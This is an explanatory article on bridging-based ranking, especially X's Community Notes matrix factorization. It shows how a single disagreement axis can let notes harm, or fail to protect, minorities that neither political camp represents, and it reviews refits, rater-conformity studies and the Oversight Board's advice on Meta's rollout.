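# Harms to minorities missed when aggregation bridges only the main political divide

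## How bridging works and how a group can fall outside it

Bridging ranks or selects items by the approval they get from people who usually disagree with each other, rather than by their total approval. The items may be social media posts, policy proposals or short corrections to false claims. X (formerly Twitter) uses bridging to decide which user-written corrections appear beneath misleading posts. Peacebuilders use it to find proposals that both sides of a conflict support.

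Any bridging system has to identify who usually disagrees with whom. It often uses a single line of disagreement, the bridging axis, with a camp of raters on either side. Raters are the people whose judgments the system combines, and they need not be the people a result affects. In the United States, the axis mostly follows the split between left and right. A single axis can cause problems for an off-axis group, one whose distinctive interests or judgments match neither camp's, such as a small religious community whose members vote for both parties. Left and right may agree on something that harms the group, or both may leave a falsehood about it uncorrected.

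### From engagement and votes to bridging

Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will click, comment or linger. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) argued that this rewards people who provoke conflict, because alarm and attacks on opponents hold attention, and that politicians and journalists learn to produce more of both. Putting the newest posts first, as some reformers want, rewards whoever posts most. Ovadya proposed bridging, which rewards posts that draw positive reactions from diverse audiences. He illustrated it with four posts and a population of two parties, green and blue, with no third group. For a green reader, the only post that members of both parties liked ranks first, even though no green member wrote it, and the most divisive post ranks last.

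YourView, an Australian site for debating policy before the 2013 federal election, used bridging before it had that name. It gave commenters more credibility when people who disagreed with them supported their comments. Twitter's Birdwatch pilot, which began in January 2021, let users write notes that add context to misleading posts and let other users rate those notes. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". An organised group can win a plain count like this, and the total does not show whether the approving raters all think alike. The team replaced the count with a bridging formula, which *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes, and the company later renamed the feature Community Notes.

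Meta, TikTok and YouTube have tried the approach too, according to *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an introduction from the International Catalan Institute for Peace. The introduction also describes online dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, in which the Alliance for Middle East Peace found five demands that more than 90% of participants on each side supported.

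### Two ways to calculate it

A designer can list the groups in advance. Remesh, a platform for collective dialogue, typically works this way and scores each comment by its lowest approval rate in any listed group (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, *The Structure of Bridging*, 2026). A comment that 90% of one group and 20% of the other approve scores 20%, and it would still score 20% if everyone in the first group approved. Polis, another dialogue platform, learns its groups from votes and multiplies their approval rates. How to find the groups and how to combine their approval rates are separate choices. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), for example, uses the two groups that Polis finds but takes the lower of their approval rates.

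Community Notes has no list of groups. It uses matrix factorization, a method that predicts ratings from a few numbers learned for each rater and each note:

predicted rating = global intercept + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

or, in symbols, $\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The global intercept is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. The rater intercept is one person's leniency, since some people like nearly everything. The factors place raters and notes on the axis. When a rater and a note fall on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and the predicted rating goes up. When they fall on opposite sides, the product is negative and it goes down. That leaves the note intercept, the part of a note's predicted helpfulness that does not depend on the rater's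 viewpoint. Community Notes publishes on it.

An ordinary recommender system uses much the same equation. Publishing notes based on their intercepts and penalising large values turn it into a bridging rule. The program picks all these numbers to minimise the squared prediction errors plus the penalty, which in the 2022 version was five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors (0.15 against 0.03). The fit therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can. If only camp A likes a note, a factor on A's side accounts for the ratings with little penalty, and the intercept stays low. No factor can account for approval from both sides, so that approval raises the intercept. Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for publication at an intercept of 0.40.

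Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the feature, stress in *The Making of Community Notes* that the system finds the divide to bridge from rating histories, not from political labels. It fits the single axis that minimizes error across all the ratings, which tends to be where the most ratings clash. A group that casts 4% of the ratings can disagree with everyone else on the matters it cares about, but accounting for that disagreement would improve the fit very little.

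Wojcik and colleagues used only one factor to avoid overfitting a small dataset. Adding a second factor reduced the prediction error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more factors as the pool of contributors grew. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that every scorer in the pipeline still used a single axis that year, and finds evidence for a second.

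### An example with 100 raters

A pool of 100 raters might have 48 people in camp A, 48 in camp B and 4 in group C. Someone writes a note that harms C, perhaps by passing off a slur about its customs as helpful context. Everyone in A and B approves the note, and everyone in C rejects it.

| Rule | Groups compared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | none; all 100 raters together | 96% |
| Minimum approval | A and B, without C | 100% |
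| Minimum approval | A and B, with two members of C in each | 96% |
| Minimum approval | A, B and C | 0% |

If the designer lists only A and B, the note gets a perfect score. If C's members have to go somewhere and two join each camp, each camp has 50 raters, of whom 48 approve. Once C has a line of its own, the score drops to zero. The note is the same in every row and so are the raters' opinions. (The last row has a price, since four people can now also stop things that the other 96 want for good reasons.)

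The learned version gives much the same result as the rows without C. Suppose that the global and rater intercepts together predict 0.5 for everybody, and that A sits at +1 on the axis, B at −1 and C's members at 0. Because both camps like the note equally, the best fit gives it a factor of zero. Its intercept is about 0.46, compared with about 0.50 without C's four ratings. The objections of the only people the note harms therefore lower its intercept by about 0.04, and it still clears the 0.40 bar. If camp B had also rejected the note, the intercept would have fallen to about zero.

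The note would also pass under a plain vote and under Birdwatch's old 84% rule. On this question, bridging between two camps amounts to majority rule for C.

### How a group loses

The note in the example does harm by publication, because the system approves and shows it. Harm by omission occurs when the system fails to approve a correction, so an existing harm continues. Suppose a false story about C is spreading, and a member of C writes an accurate note correcting it. If the other 96 raters reject the note, it scores zero when only A and B are on the list, and 4% when C's members are spread over the camps. The story stays up without a correction. Harm by omission is harder to notice because people can see a bad note and complain about it, but an unpublished correction is one of the roughly nine in ten notes on X that never appear.

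A and B may rate this way because they don't notice what is at stake for C. A word that C's members recognise as an insult can look neutral to outsiders, who then approve a note containing it in good faith. A falsehood about C may also seem too obscure for them to bother with, so the correction gets too few ratings to count.

Raters on both sides of the axis may also notice the harm to group C and not mind. If both sides dislike C, that is worse for C than ignorance, because bridging rewards joint approval and a hostile note then counts as common ground. Explaining the harm to raters would do little, and so would a second learned axis if the people at both ends of it also dislike C.

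Alternatively, C's members may not rate at all. The Birdwatch pilot admitted only users with a phone number from a trusted US carrier, two-factor authentication and no rule violation in the past year, and people who are not on a platform cannot rate there. Without the four rejections in the example, all 96 remaining raters approve. Adding C to the list of groups no longer helps, because C has no approval rate to include.

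Lastly, C's members may rate notes but be too few to affect the outcome. The 2022 procedure ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It then fitted the model twice, and between the two fits it dropped any rater whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This filter was meant to keep careless raters from influencing the scores, and together with a similar test for note authors it removed about half of all raters. But a member of C who keeps rejecting notes that both camps approve can also fall below 66%, and then her ratings of all other notes are discarded too. Andreou and Sirivianos list rater filtering in the current pipeline as well. They also point out that outsiders can't tell whether a note is unpublished because the single axis cannot represent the disagreement it bridges or because too few people have rated it.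 In small language communities, they mostly find a shortage of ratings.

The right remedy depends on why bridging misses C. Recruiting more raters from C may help when few or none of the raters belong to it, but if C is 4% of the population, it cannot outvote a hostile 96%.

### The case for bridging

Minorities would not necessarily fare better without bridging. If A had 60 people, B had 36 and C still had four, but C were an ally of B, a note that maligns C and that only A supports would win a plain vote with 60%. Under bridging it would score zero, because B rejects it. When one of the two camps sides with a minority, as may be the case for many minorities in a polarised country, bridging lets them block a note that would win a plain vote. Adding more raters from A's side does not change the result. Baxter and colleagues give this resistance to manipulation as one of the reasons they chose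 the formula.

The bar for publishing a note is also high. Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss some good notes rather than publish bad ones, and Andreou and Sirivianos report that X publishes 10.85% of notes worldwide. A system that publishes so few notes has fewer chances to publish a harmful one.

The notes it does publish also seem to be better. In a December 2021 survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that Twitter users who saw notes picked by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than users who saw no note. Users who saw baseline notes, which had passed the 84% vote, were 22% less likely to agree. Republicans found the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Democrats found them about three points more helpful.

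*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives a reason why bridging should work. Suppose group A tends to believe a false claim and group B tends to doubt it. A reply that only A likes probably repeats the falsehood, while one that only B likes may be correct but will not change minds in A. A reply that both groups like is likely to be accurate, since the doubters accept it, and persuasive, since the believers do. Users make this judgment instead of the company, which matters to anyone who doesn't trust platforms to make it. Baxter and colleagues add that a correct note may lower trust in all the other notes if half the audience thinks it is unfair.

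### The groups it leaves out

This is a strong argument, and it often holds when the alternative is a plain vote or a feed that rewards outrage. But bridging protects a minority only when one camp withholds approval on the minority's behalf. It does not protect a group that both camps dislike, that neither camp knows or cares about, or whose members are spread so evenly across the camps that neither takes up its cause. A camp that sides with a minority on most questions, such as taxes, can still desert it on questions about the minority itself, and bridging then leaves the minority exposed.

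Peng and Grimmelmann's reasoning holds only if someone in A or B doubts the claim. If both groups believe a falsehood about C, the only doubters are in C, and approval from A and B is no evidence of accuracy. Baxter and colleagues, who built the system, observe that people who have disagreed a great deal tend to agree only on very accurate notes. They also acknowledge that when everyone already agrees about a topic, raters will accept a note that is less well written or has a weaker source. Topics on which A and B share a prejudice fall into this second category.

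The high bar guards against publication and makes omission more likely. A majority vote would not always do worse. In the earlier example with camps of 60 and 36, C could instead be an ally of A, the larger camp. A correction that defends C would then win a plain vote with 64% but score zero under bridging, because B rejects it. The survey comparison of bridging with the 84% rule divides respondents by party, so it measures success along the same axis that the formula bridges.

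Proponents of bridging saw much of this early. They have pointed out that some people on the left and some on the right share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, that this prejudice is itself a bridge, and that designers may therefore have to limit what a system rewards. They have also warned that bridging one divide can deepen another, and that a formula may be unable to weigh the two effects. They leave open whether anyone should try to bridge a divide when one side has no respect for human rights.

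In *Algorithmic systems designed to reduce polarization could hurt democracy not help it*, published by Tech Policy Press, Austin Clyde argued that democracy rests on divided power and on the equal standing of citizens who hold rights. Ovadya, in reply, granted that a heavy-handed version of bridging might hamper necessary activism and advocacy. If Clyde is right, a score of 96% is not enough to decide whether the note about C should appear.

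Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single partition of the participants, which may miss important divisions, and propose using many. To score a comment, their method uses each of the other comments to split participants into those who approve of that other comment and those who don't, then averages the scores from all the splits. This helps C a little with the harmful note. Suppose nine other comments divide A from B, with two members of C on each side, and only C approves of a tenth. If the score on each split is the lower of the two sides' approval rates, the note scores 96% on nine splits and zero on the tenth, for an average of 86.4%, which is still very high.

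Ovadya would have citizens' assemblies decide what the ranking should reward. In each assembly, a representative sample of the affected population would hear from experts and interested parties and then deliberate. In the example, an assembly of 100 people would include about four members of C. They could explain the harm to the others, which a "not helpful" rating hardly allows, and that might well be enough if A and B had approved the note out of ignorance. If A and B share a hostility toward C, the assembly could still vote 96 to 4 against C's members.

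## X's Community Notes and the disagreements a single axis drops

X releases the ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can refit the model and check what its single axis leaves out. In the United States, that axis is close to the party divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, ran the one-factor model on ratings up to March 2025. They found that 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of the notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. The same divide shows in what X publishes. In the US, X published 39.0% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, but only 6.0% of notes about parties and presidential candidates.

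A one-factor model produces one axis whatever the ratings contain, so it can't show whether raters also disagree about something else. Finding out requires fitting more factors and checking whether they explain the ratings better.

### Refitting the ratings with two factors

Andreou and Sirivianos took X's data release of 14 June 2026 and applied the same minimum numbers of ratings per note and per rater as the 2022 procedure. That left 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people on 2.33 million notes. They gave each rater and each note two factors instead of one, so that the last term of the prediction becomes

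$f_{u1} f_{n1} + f_{u2} f_{n2}$

and they kept the penalties from X's published code. Two people can now share a position on the first axis and sit at opposite ends of the second. As a check on the method, they looked at the note intercepts from an earlier one-factor version. If one picks a published note and a rejected note at random, the published one has the higher intercept 99.3% of the time.

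A model with more factors will nearly always fit its training data better, so a better fit proves little. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore held out 2% of the ratings and measured each version's root mean squared error in predicting them. Ratings are 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factors per rater and note | Error on held-out ratings | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (intercepts only) | 0.3771 | |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
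| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

The improvements are calculated from unrounded errors. The second factor reduces the error by about a quarter as much as the first, and the third reduces it by almost nothing. Across five random splits of the data, the second factor always reduced the error by at least 0.015. These figures come from the smaller release of 5 July 2026, which has 55.7 million usable ratings, because X keeps only its newest release online and the June file disappeared before the three-factor run was complete. On the June ratings, adding a second factor cut the error from 0.2936 to 0.2784. The Birdwatch team stopped at one factor because its dataset was small, and that reason no longer applies.

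To test whether a flexible model would find a second axis in any data, Andreou and Sirivianos kept the record of who rated which note but randomly shuffled the ratings. On the shuffled data, the two-factor fit predicted held-out ratings no better than intercepts alone, yet its two axes still split the variance of the note factors evenly. The split on the real data is 57% to 43%, which is not strong evidence for a second axis because noise produces a similar figure. The evidence is the drop in held-out error, which does not occur on the shuffled data.

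Andreou and Sirivianos also tested whether the second factor only records what a note is about. They removed all the notes they had labelled as about COVID or Ukraine, the topics furthest out on the second axis, then learned each rater's two positions from eight other topics and held them fixed. For each removed topic, they fitted the notes' factors on half of the ratings and predicted the other half. On COVID notes, the error was 0.3835 with intercepts alone, 0.3348 with the first axis added and 0.2705 with both axes. On Ukraine notes, the corresponding errors were 0.3831, 0.3517 and 0.2822. The second axis reduced the error more than the first on both topics, and its gain vanished when they shuffled the second positions among raters. So how a person rates notes about guns or the climate helps predict how she will rate a note about COVID, beyond what her position on the main axis predicts.

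### What the second axis measures

Nobody asked the raters what they believe, so any name for the second axis is a guess based on the topics. COVID and Ukraine are far from zero on it, while immigration, which splits the first axis more than any other topic, is close to zero. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. That interpretation fits Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that, in several countries, X's single factor lines up partly with hostility to elites as well as with left and right. One would expect this if a single number represented two disagreements.

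The transfer test shows that some second disagreement carries over from topic to topic, but not that the disagreement is about institutions. The second axis it recovers correlates only weakly with the main fit's second axis, and no more strongly than with its first. Part of the second axis may also be regional or linguistic. X sorts raters into groups by region, country or language, and among raters with at least 50 ratings, these groups account for 7.1% of the variance on the second axis, compared with 3.9% on the first.

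Every rater has a position on the second axis, whatever its right name, and the positions form a gradient with no separate camps, even among the most active raters. The axis therefore does not represent a minority group. People who distrust health agencies can belong to any religion or ethnic group. The refit establishes that one number per person loses information, but not whether a second number would recover a small group's viewpoint.

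### Notes that divide people only on the second axis

The information lost by using a single axis concerns notes that X leaves unpublished. Andreou and Sirivianos took notes with at least 100 ratings, kept the fifth that divided raters least on the first axis, and sorted those by their distance from zero on the second. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the nearest fifth and 11.7% in the furthest. The 100-rating minimum helps account for the fact that notes far from zero on the second axis attract only about half as many ratings, and notes with few ratings rarely go public. Without the minimum, the published share falls proportionally further, from 45.8% to 2.7%.

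Andreou and Sirivianos stress that adding a second factor would not get these notes published under X's current rule, and that some of them may simply be worse notes. X decides what to publish by the note intercept, and these notes have low intercepts whether the model has one factor or two. Across the five groups, without any minimum number of ratings, the average intercept falls from 0.79 to 0.58 with one factor and from 0.80 to 0.56 with two. The refit uses a different scale from X's pipeline, so these numbers can't be compared with the 0.40 threshold.

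With one factor, such a note looks only mildly partisan and not very helpful. Adding a second factor shows that people at one end of the second axis find the note helpful and people at the other end don't.

X could then require approval from both ends of both axes, which is stricter than today's rule, or accept approval across either axis, which is looser. Andreou and Sirivianos do not choose between these rules. For an off-axis group, the stricter rule would reduce harm by publication but increase harm by omission.

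### Why a small group disappears

The second axis appeared in the refit because it involves very many raters and notes. A small group's disagreement is a much weaker pattern, and a short calculation shows how much weaker.

Suppose every rater rates every note, and a group that makes up a share $s$ of the raters differs from everyone else by $c$ on $M$ notes. If the others give such a note an average of $a$, the group gives it $a + c$ and the overall average is $a + sc$. Members of the group are then $(1-s)c$ away from the average, and everyone else is $sc$ away. The mean squared distance is

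$s(1-s)^2c^2 + (1-s)s^2c^2 = c^2 s(1-s)$

Over all $M$ notes, a factor that separates the group from the rest could account for $c^2 \times s(1-s) \times M$ of squared variation per rater.

The value of $s(1-s)$ is 0.25 for two camps of equal size and 0.0384 for a group of 4%. If the group differs from everyone else as sharply as the camps differ from each other, but on a tenth as many notes, its variation is about 1.5% of the main axis's (0.0384 / 0.25 / 10).

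| Group's share of raters | Variation relative to the main axis, on as many notes | On a tenth as many notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 36.0% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 7.5% |

A tenth is probably too high. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted political posts by topic, 7.2% were about equality, a category that covers all disadvantaged groups as well as social class, redistribution and discrimination.

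The best single factor follows the main axis exactly, without leaning even slightly toward the group. Suppose the main pattern has a variation of 100 and the group's pattern 1.5. A factor tilted from the main pattern toward the group's by an angle $\theta$ accounts for $100\cos^2\theta + 1.5\sin^2\theta$, which is largest when $\theta$ is zero. This would still be true if the group's variation were 99. Apart from a small effect on the intercepts, the group's disagreement ends up among the prediction errors, together with the effects of carelessness and chance.

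Real data violate both main assumptions. The first is that everybody rates everything, but in the June release, raters had rated fewer than one in 10,000 of the possible rater-note pairs. If members of a 4% group seek out the notes about themselves and cast 20% of the ratings there, $s(1-s)$ on those notes rises to 0.16, and the 1.5% becomes 6.4%. If they stay away, the 1.5% shrinks.

The second assumption is that the two patterns are independent: the group's members split evenly between the camps, and the notes that set the group apart are unrelated to those that divide the camps. If most of the group sides with one camp, and on the same notes, the main axis picks up part of its disagreement, and to that extent the group isn't off-axis. (The sum also supposes that the group likes some of the notes more than other people do and some less. If it disliked them all, the rater intercepts would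 absorb a little of the difference.)

A designer who adds factors only while prediction clearly improves would probably stop before reaching a group at 1.5%. The second factor went to what Andreou and Sirivianos call trust in institutions. Squaring the errors in their table, to match the calculation, shows that the second factor removed about 24% as much error as the first, and the third about 1%. A group at 1.5% would therefore be a candidate for the third factor, whose gain is so small that Andreou and Sirivianos can't tell whether it reflects a real pattern or overfitting. The comparison is rough because it sets error on unseen ratings against an idealised sum.

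A single axis can fit the data well even when people have more than one disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks showing that when parties are strongly polarised, legislators vote along party lines and one dimension describes their votes well, even if they differ on several underlying issues.

### Raters who seldom rate

A group's weight in the fit depends on its share of the ratings, which can be far below its share of the people. In the June data, the most active 1% of raters cast 23.1% of all ratings, and the most active 10% cast 61.5%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 28.9% of the 1.1 million people enrolled by March 2025 had rated fewer than ten notes, so the fit excludes them.

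People who clear that bar but rate little run into regularization, the penalty on large values. Given the notes' factors, the best value for a rater's factor is

$f_u = \dfrac{\sum_n f_n\, y_{un}}{\lambda + \sum_n f_n^2}$

where $y_{un}$ is what remains of her rating after one subtracts the intercepts, $\lambda$ is the penalty of 0.03, and the sums run over the notes she has rated. Each rating adds to the sums while $\lambda$ stays the same. For someone with few ratings, $\lambda$ is a large part of the denominator and pulls her factor toward zero.

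Suppose a model had an extra axis for the small group, on which notes about the group had factors of 0.1 or −0.1 and all other notes had zero. For a member who has rated three of the notes about her group, the squared factors in the denominator sum to 0.03, which equals the penalty, so the fit halves her position. If she has rated 30, the fit keeps 91% of it. Her ratings of other notes add nothing on this axis. The penalty therefore shrinks positions most when few notes carry information about them, and these are the positions that a group most needs the model to learn.

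Even the main political divide is hard to see among people who have rated few notes. The positions of all raters in the refit form a single peak in the middle of the first axis. Two camps appear only when Andreou and Sirivianos restrict the data to people with at least 50 ratings.

The penalty is useful because a handful of ratings is weak evidence about anyone, and without a penalty the model would fit chance patterns as if they were opinions. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X decides how much polarizing material stays without a note when it sets the strength of these penalties and the publication threshold.

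### Pressure to agree with the result

X grades its raters, and people who know how they will be graded may not give the honest opinions assumed so far. In September 2022 the platform introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when someone's ratings match the eventual status of a note and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. A writer loses that ability if at least three of her five latest notes end up as "Not Helpful".

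In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this led people to side with the expected winner in their ratings. For each week from June 2022 to May 2023, they reran X's published code on the ratings up to that week to track every rater's position, and they compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. By "minority" they mean the smaller camp on the main axis, which had about two-fifths of raters at the start. Their evidence concerns one side of the political divide and applies to off-axis groups only by analogy.

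The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members' average distance from zero fell from 0.522 to 0.413. New arrivals could have caused both declines without anyone changing their behaviour, so Alimohammadi and colleagues compared people who were rating before October with people who joined in the following three months. By January the established raters had moved toward the majority by 0.049 on average, while the newcomers had hardly moved. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's side and how they rated it dropped from 0.79 to 0.53.

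People in the smaller camp also shifted away from controversial topics. In a cohort of 1,052 established raters, the share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to notes on these topics fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's between the 12 weeks before the change and the 12 weeks after (p = 0.028). They did not rate less overall, and may have rated slightly more. The share of posts whose first note went public rose on all topics, because X relaxed its standard at about the same time, but it rose by about nine percentage points more on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones.

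It is hard to say how much of this is due to Rating Impact, because no comparable group of raters was exempt from the policy. Twitter made the notes visible to all its US users in October 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company at the end of that month, so people had other reasons to change how they rated. The topic labels are also debatable, because the researchers count the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial and climate change as uncontroversial. They found a similar gap when they defined controversy by how far a note's factor is from zero, which makes the labels less of a concern. They call the topic comparisons descriptive, which seems right. The movement of established raters toward the majority is the more persuasive result.

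Alimohammadi and colleagues also model the incentive, assuming that a rater reports a weighted average of her own judgment and the result she expects. If she thinks a note deserves 0, expects it to end up at 1 and gives her own view a weight of 70%, she reports 0.3. (Real raters have to choose among 0, 0.5 and 1.) The model also assumes that she gives her own view less weight as a note becomes more controversial. The researchers prove that, under these conditions, the estimated helpfulness of at least some notes stays wrong however many ratings come in. The fitted model also places the mildest members of the smaller camp on the majority's side, so the camp looks smaller than it is.

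A group of 4% has more reason to conform than a camp of 40%. Suppose one of its members writes accurate corrections of falsehoods about the group, and both camps reject them. The corrections are marked "Not Helpful", and once three out of five have that status, she can't write any more. Other members who rate the corrections as helpful lose Rating Impact. The easy way for members to stay in good standing is to avoid writing or rating notes about their own group.

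Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting people by how predictable their ratings are, given their position, instead of rewarding agreement with the result. They fit the usual model, compute the variance of the gaps between each person's actual and predicted ratings, and fit the model again with that person's ratings weighted by one over the variance. Someone who reliably disagrees with the majority in the way their position predicts has small gaps and keeps their influence. On ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, this reduced the median error of predictions a week ahead by 28% and the mean error by 5.7%. They prove that these weights give the most precise estimates of any in their class if people rate honestly, but leave open whether the weights would make people rate more honestly.

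Weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are should help the smaller camp, but it could leave an off-axis group worse off, because the predictions come from a model with one axis. If a member of the group disagrees with both camps about notes on the group, the model can't predict those ratings and she looks erratic. Suppose the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings averages 0.09 for a typical rater. Hers is the same on nine notes in ten, but 0.64 on the tenth, which concerns her group. Her average is then 0.145, and her weight is about 62% of a typical rater's on every note she rates, including notes about taxes. The weighting is safe for her only if the model already has an axis for the disagreement.

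### Separate models for languages and topics

X fits several versions of the model and reconciles their results into a final status. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which introduces a dataset of notes, summarises this procedure. According to X's ranking documentation (Community Notes, 2025), the versions share the same logic and parameters but use different subsets of the ratings. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, list five. The Core model covers places where the feature is well established, such as the United States, and the Expansion and ExpansionPlus models cover places where it is newer. The Group model serves communities that don't speak English. CoreWithTopics applies to a preset list of topics on which X wants a higher standard of agreement across viewpoints.

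Slicing could help a small group. In the calculation above, the 4% group counted for so little partly because it differed from the others on only a tenth as many notes. A slice that holds only notes about the group removes that disadvantage. If the two camps agree with each other about those notes, the largest disagreement in the slice may be between the group and everyone else, and the single factor would then separate the group from the rest.

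Such a topic model would keep X from publishing the harmful note in the example with 100 raters, which only the four members of group C reject. With C at one end of the axis and everybody else at the other, the factor accounts for the split, and the note's intercept drops from 0.46 to about zero. But an accurate correction that C approves and the other 96 reject would also have an intercept of about zero, so X would not publish it either. The model could prevent the harm done when harmful notes are published, but it would not reduce the harm done when accurate ones are withheld.

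X decides which topics get a separate model. For each topic, the company starts from a few seed words, labels the posts that contain them, and trains a classifier that extends the label to similar posts. It then fits the model to the ratings of notes on that topic. The version of the code that Alimohammadi and colleagues used had four topics: the war in Ukraine, the conflict in Gaza, scams, and Messi and Ronaldo. The Gaza topic comes nearest to the concerns of particular minorities in Western countries, and X evidently chose it because the conflict is heavily contested. The company has no similar reason to create a topic for a group that most people agree about or don't care about.

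The topic models do help dissenters in one way, by skipping the Core model's rater filter, which would remove too many ratings from a smaller dataset. A member of C whom the filter has excluded from the Core model can therefore still have their ratings counted in a topic model, if one covers notes about C.

Group models help most when a minority has its own language. If its members rate mainly notes in that language, a model fitted to those ratings takes its axis from their disagreements instead of the majority's. The models don't help a religious minority or disabled people, who mostly read and write the same language as everyone around them. A smaller group within a language community has the same problem C started with. The models also don't cover every small language. Andreou and Sirivianos found 1,921 notes in Greek script, of which 1,885 had no modelling group in X's records. X published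 149 of the 1,921, and a Group model had decided none of those.

Two other checks in X's pipeline might stop a harmful note. One is another matrix factorization, which scores how far raters agree that a note is harassment or abuse. Because it measures consensus, it protects a group only if people outside the group recognise the abuse. The other raises a note's threshold when "Incorrect" ratings are surprisingly common among people the model predicted were unlikely to give them. Objections from an off-axis group could well meet this condition, because the axis doesn't predict them. If enough members of C rated a false note about C as incorrect, they might raise its threshold or even block it, but neither check would help them publish a correction.

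## Meta's plan to take Community Notes outside the United States

On 7 January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced that it would stop working with professional fact-checkers in the United States and let users write notes instead. Tests began that March. According to Engadget's *Facebook, Instagram and Threads will start testing Community Notes on March 18*, Meta would initially use X's open-source algorithm for the ratings and planned to extend the approach worldwide.

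X's team had developed that algorithm with American raters, and other countries divide along other lines. Meta asked the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its moderation decisions, how to decide which countries to leave out. The Board accepted the request on 19 November 2025. *Community Notes PAO*, the company's public page on the exchange, lists five factors that Meta had suggested: low freedom of expression, no free press, government restrictions on the internet, low digital literacy, and whether a country has enough disagreement for the algorithm to work. None of these factors concerns minorities or what people in a country disagree about.

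The Oversight Board replied on 26 March 2026, after receiving 23 public comments and holding two roundtables. Its reply, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, neither endorses nor opposes the expansion. It warns that notes could favour dominant political, ethnic or linguistic groups and marginalise minorities, a danger missing from Meta's list.

### How the wrong axis can endanger a minority

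Meta's system, like X's, places contributors by their past ratings alone, and Meta told the Board that it has no data on their politics or on what each note is about. An expert whom the Board consulted drew out what this means. A country may have a prominent divide between liberals and conservatives, while its contributors rate notes according to whether the post contains a meme or praises a particular soccer star. The algorithm will then learn that divide, because it explains the ratings best. (The example is less far-fetched than it sounds, since X's code has a separate topic for Messi and Ronaldo.)

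If the axis separates the fans of two players, a note passes when both sets of fans like it. Suppose the country's violence is between a religious majority and a minority, and most fans of both players belong to the majority. A note that smears the minority can then pass because both sets of fans like it. The Board warns that in conflicts, the system could bridge dominant groups that share a hostility toward a third group, and that the resulting notes could incite violence.

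The axis can also follow a real social division but miss the one relevant to the harm. The Board names ethnicity, religion, language and caste as divisions that may cross. Suppose that 100 raters split evenly between two languages and the axis follows language. In each camp, 80% of raters belong to the majority religion and 20% to a minority one. Everyone in the majority approves a note that smears the minority, and everyone in the minority rejects it. The note gets 80% approval in both camps, so the axis does not capture the disagreement. Under the same starting assumptions as the earlier 100-rater example, the minority is still large enough to block the note, because its intercept is about 0.30 and Birdwatch required 0.40 in 2022.

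Poor internet access can remove that protection. If members of the minority are only a third as likely as others to be online, they make up about 8% of raters. The note then gets 92% support in both camps, its intercept rises to 0.42, and it passes the threshold, although nobody has changed their mind about it. A correction that only the minority supports would fail with or without this gap in access.

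The Board says that shared prejudice can bridge groups that otherwise disagree, and that the danger grows when few of the people targeted are contributors. Its one concrete example comes from evidence that South Asian organisations sent it about notes in India. The Board questions how far that evidence generalises but finds the risk plausible enough for Meta to assess it carefully.

### What the Board recommended

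| Condition in a country | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Omit at first, until Meta shows that it can protect contributors |
| Major election with serious risks | Do not launch before or during it if safeguards are insufficient |
| History of large disinformation networks | Omit at first |
| Crisis or protracted conflict | Do not launch |
| Languages that Meta cannot support | Delay |
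| Divisions behind violence that do not fit one axis | "Extreme caution", but no automatic exclusion |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Omit |

For countries whose divisions don't fit one axis, "extreme caution" means a staged rollout. Meta would start in places similar to those where it already has data, test how the system performs, and move to more complicated societies later. It would also consult experts on each country's divisions. The Board points to the Varieties of Democracy project's democracy rankings, but notes that they reveal more about how polarised a country is than about what polarises it.

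Starting with familiar places is prudent, but a good result in one of them is weak evidence about a country with different divisions. Meta most needs to examine the notes from the later stages of the expansion.

The Board also tells Meta to give more weight to harms that notes create than to harms they fail to prevent, which is close to the distinction between harm by publication and harm by omission. By the Board's own description, a note built on shared prejudice is a harm of the first kind. Yet it advises only caution in countries where the algorithm would bridge just one of several divisions, even though it advises leaving out countries with poor internet access. The Board grants that every society has several divisions to some extent, so a strict rule would exclude nearly every country. Its separate rule for conflicts does cover some of the worst cases.

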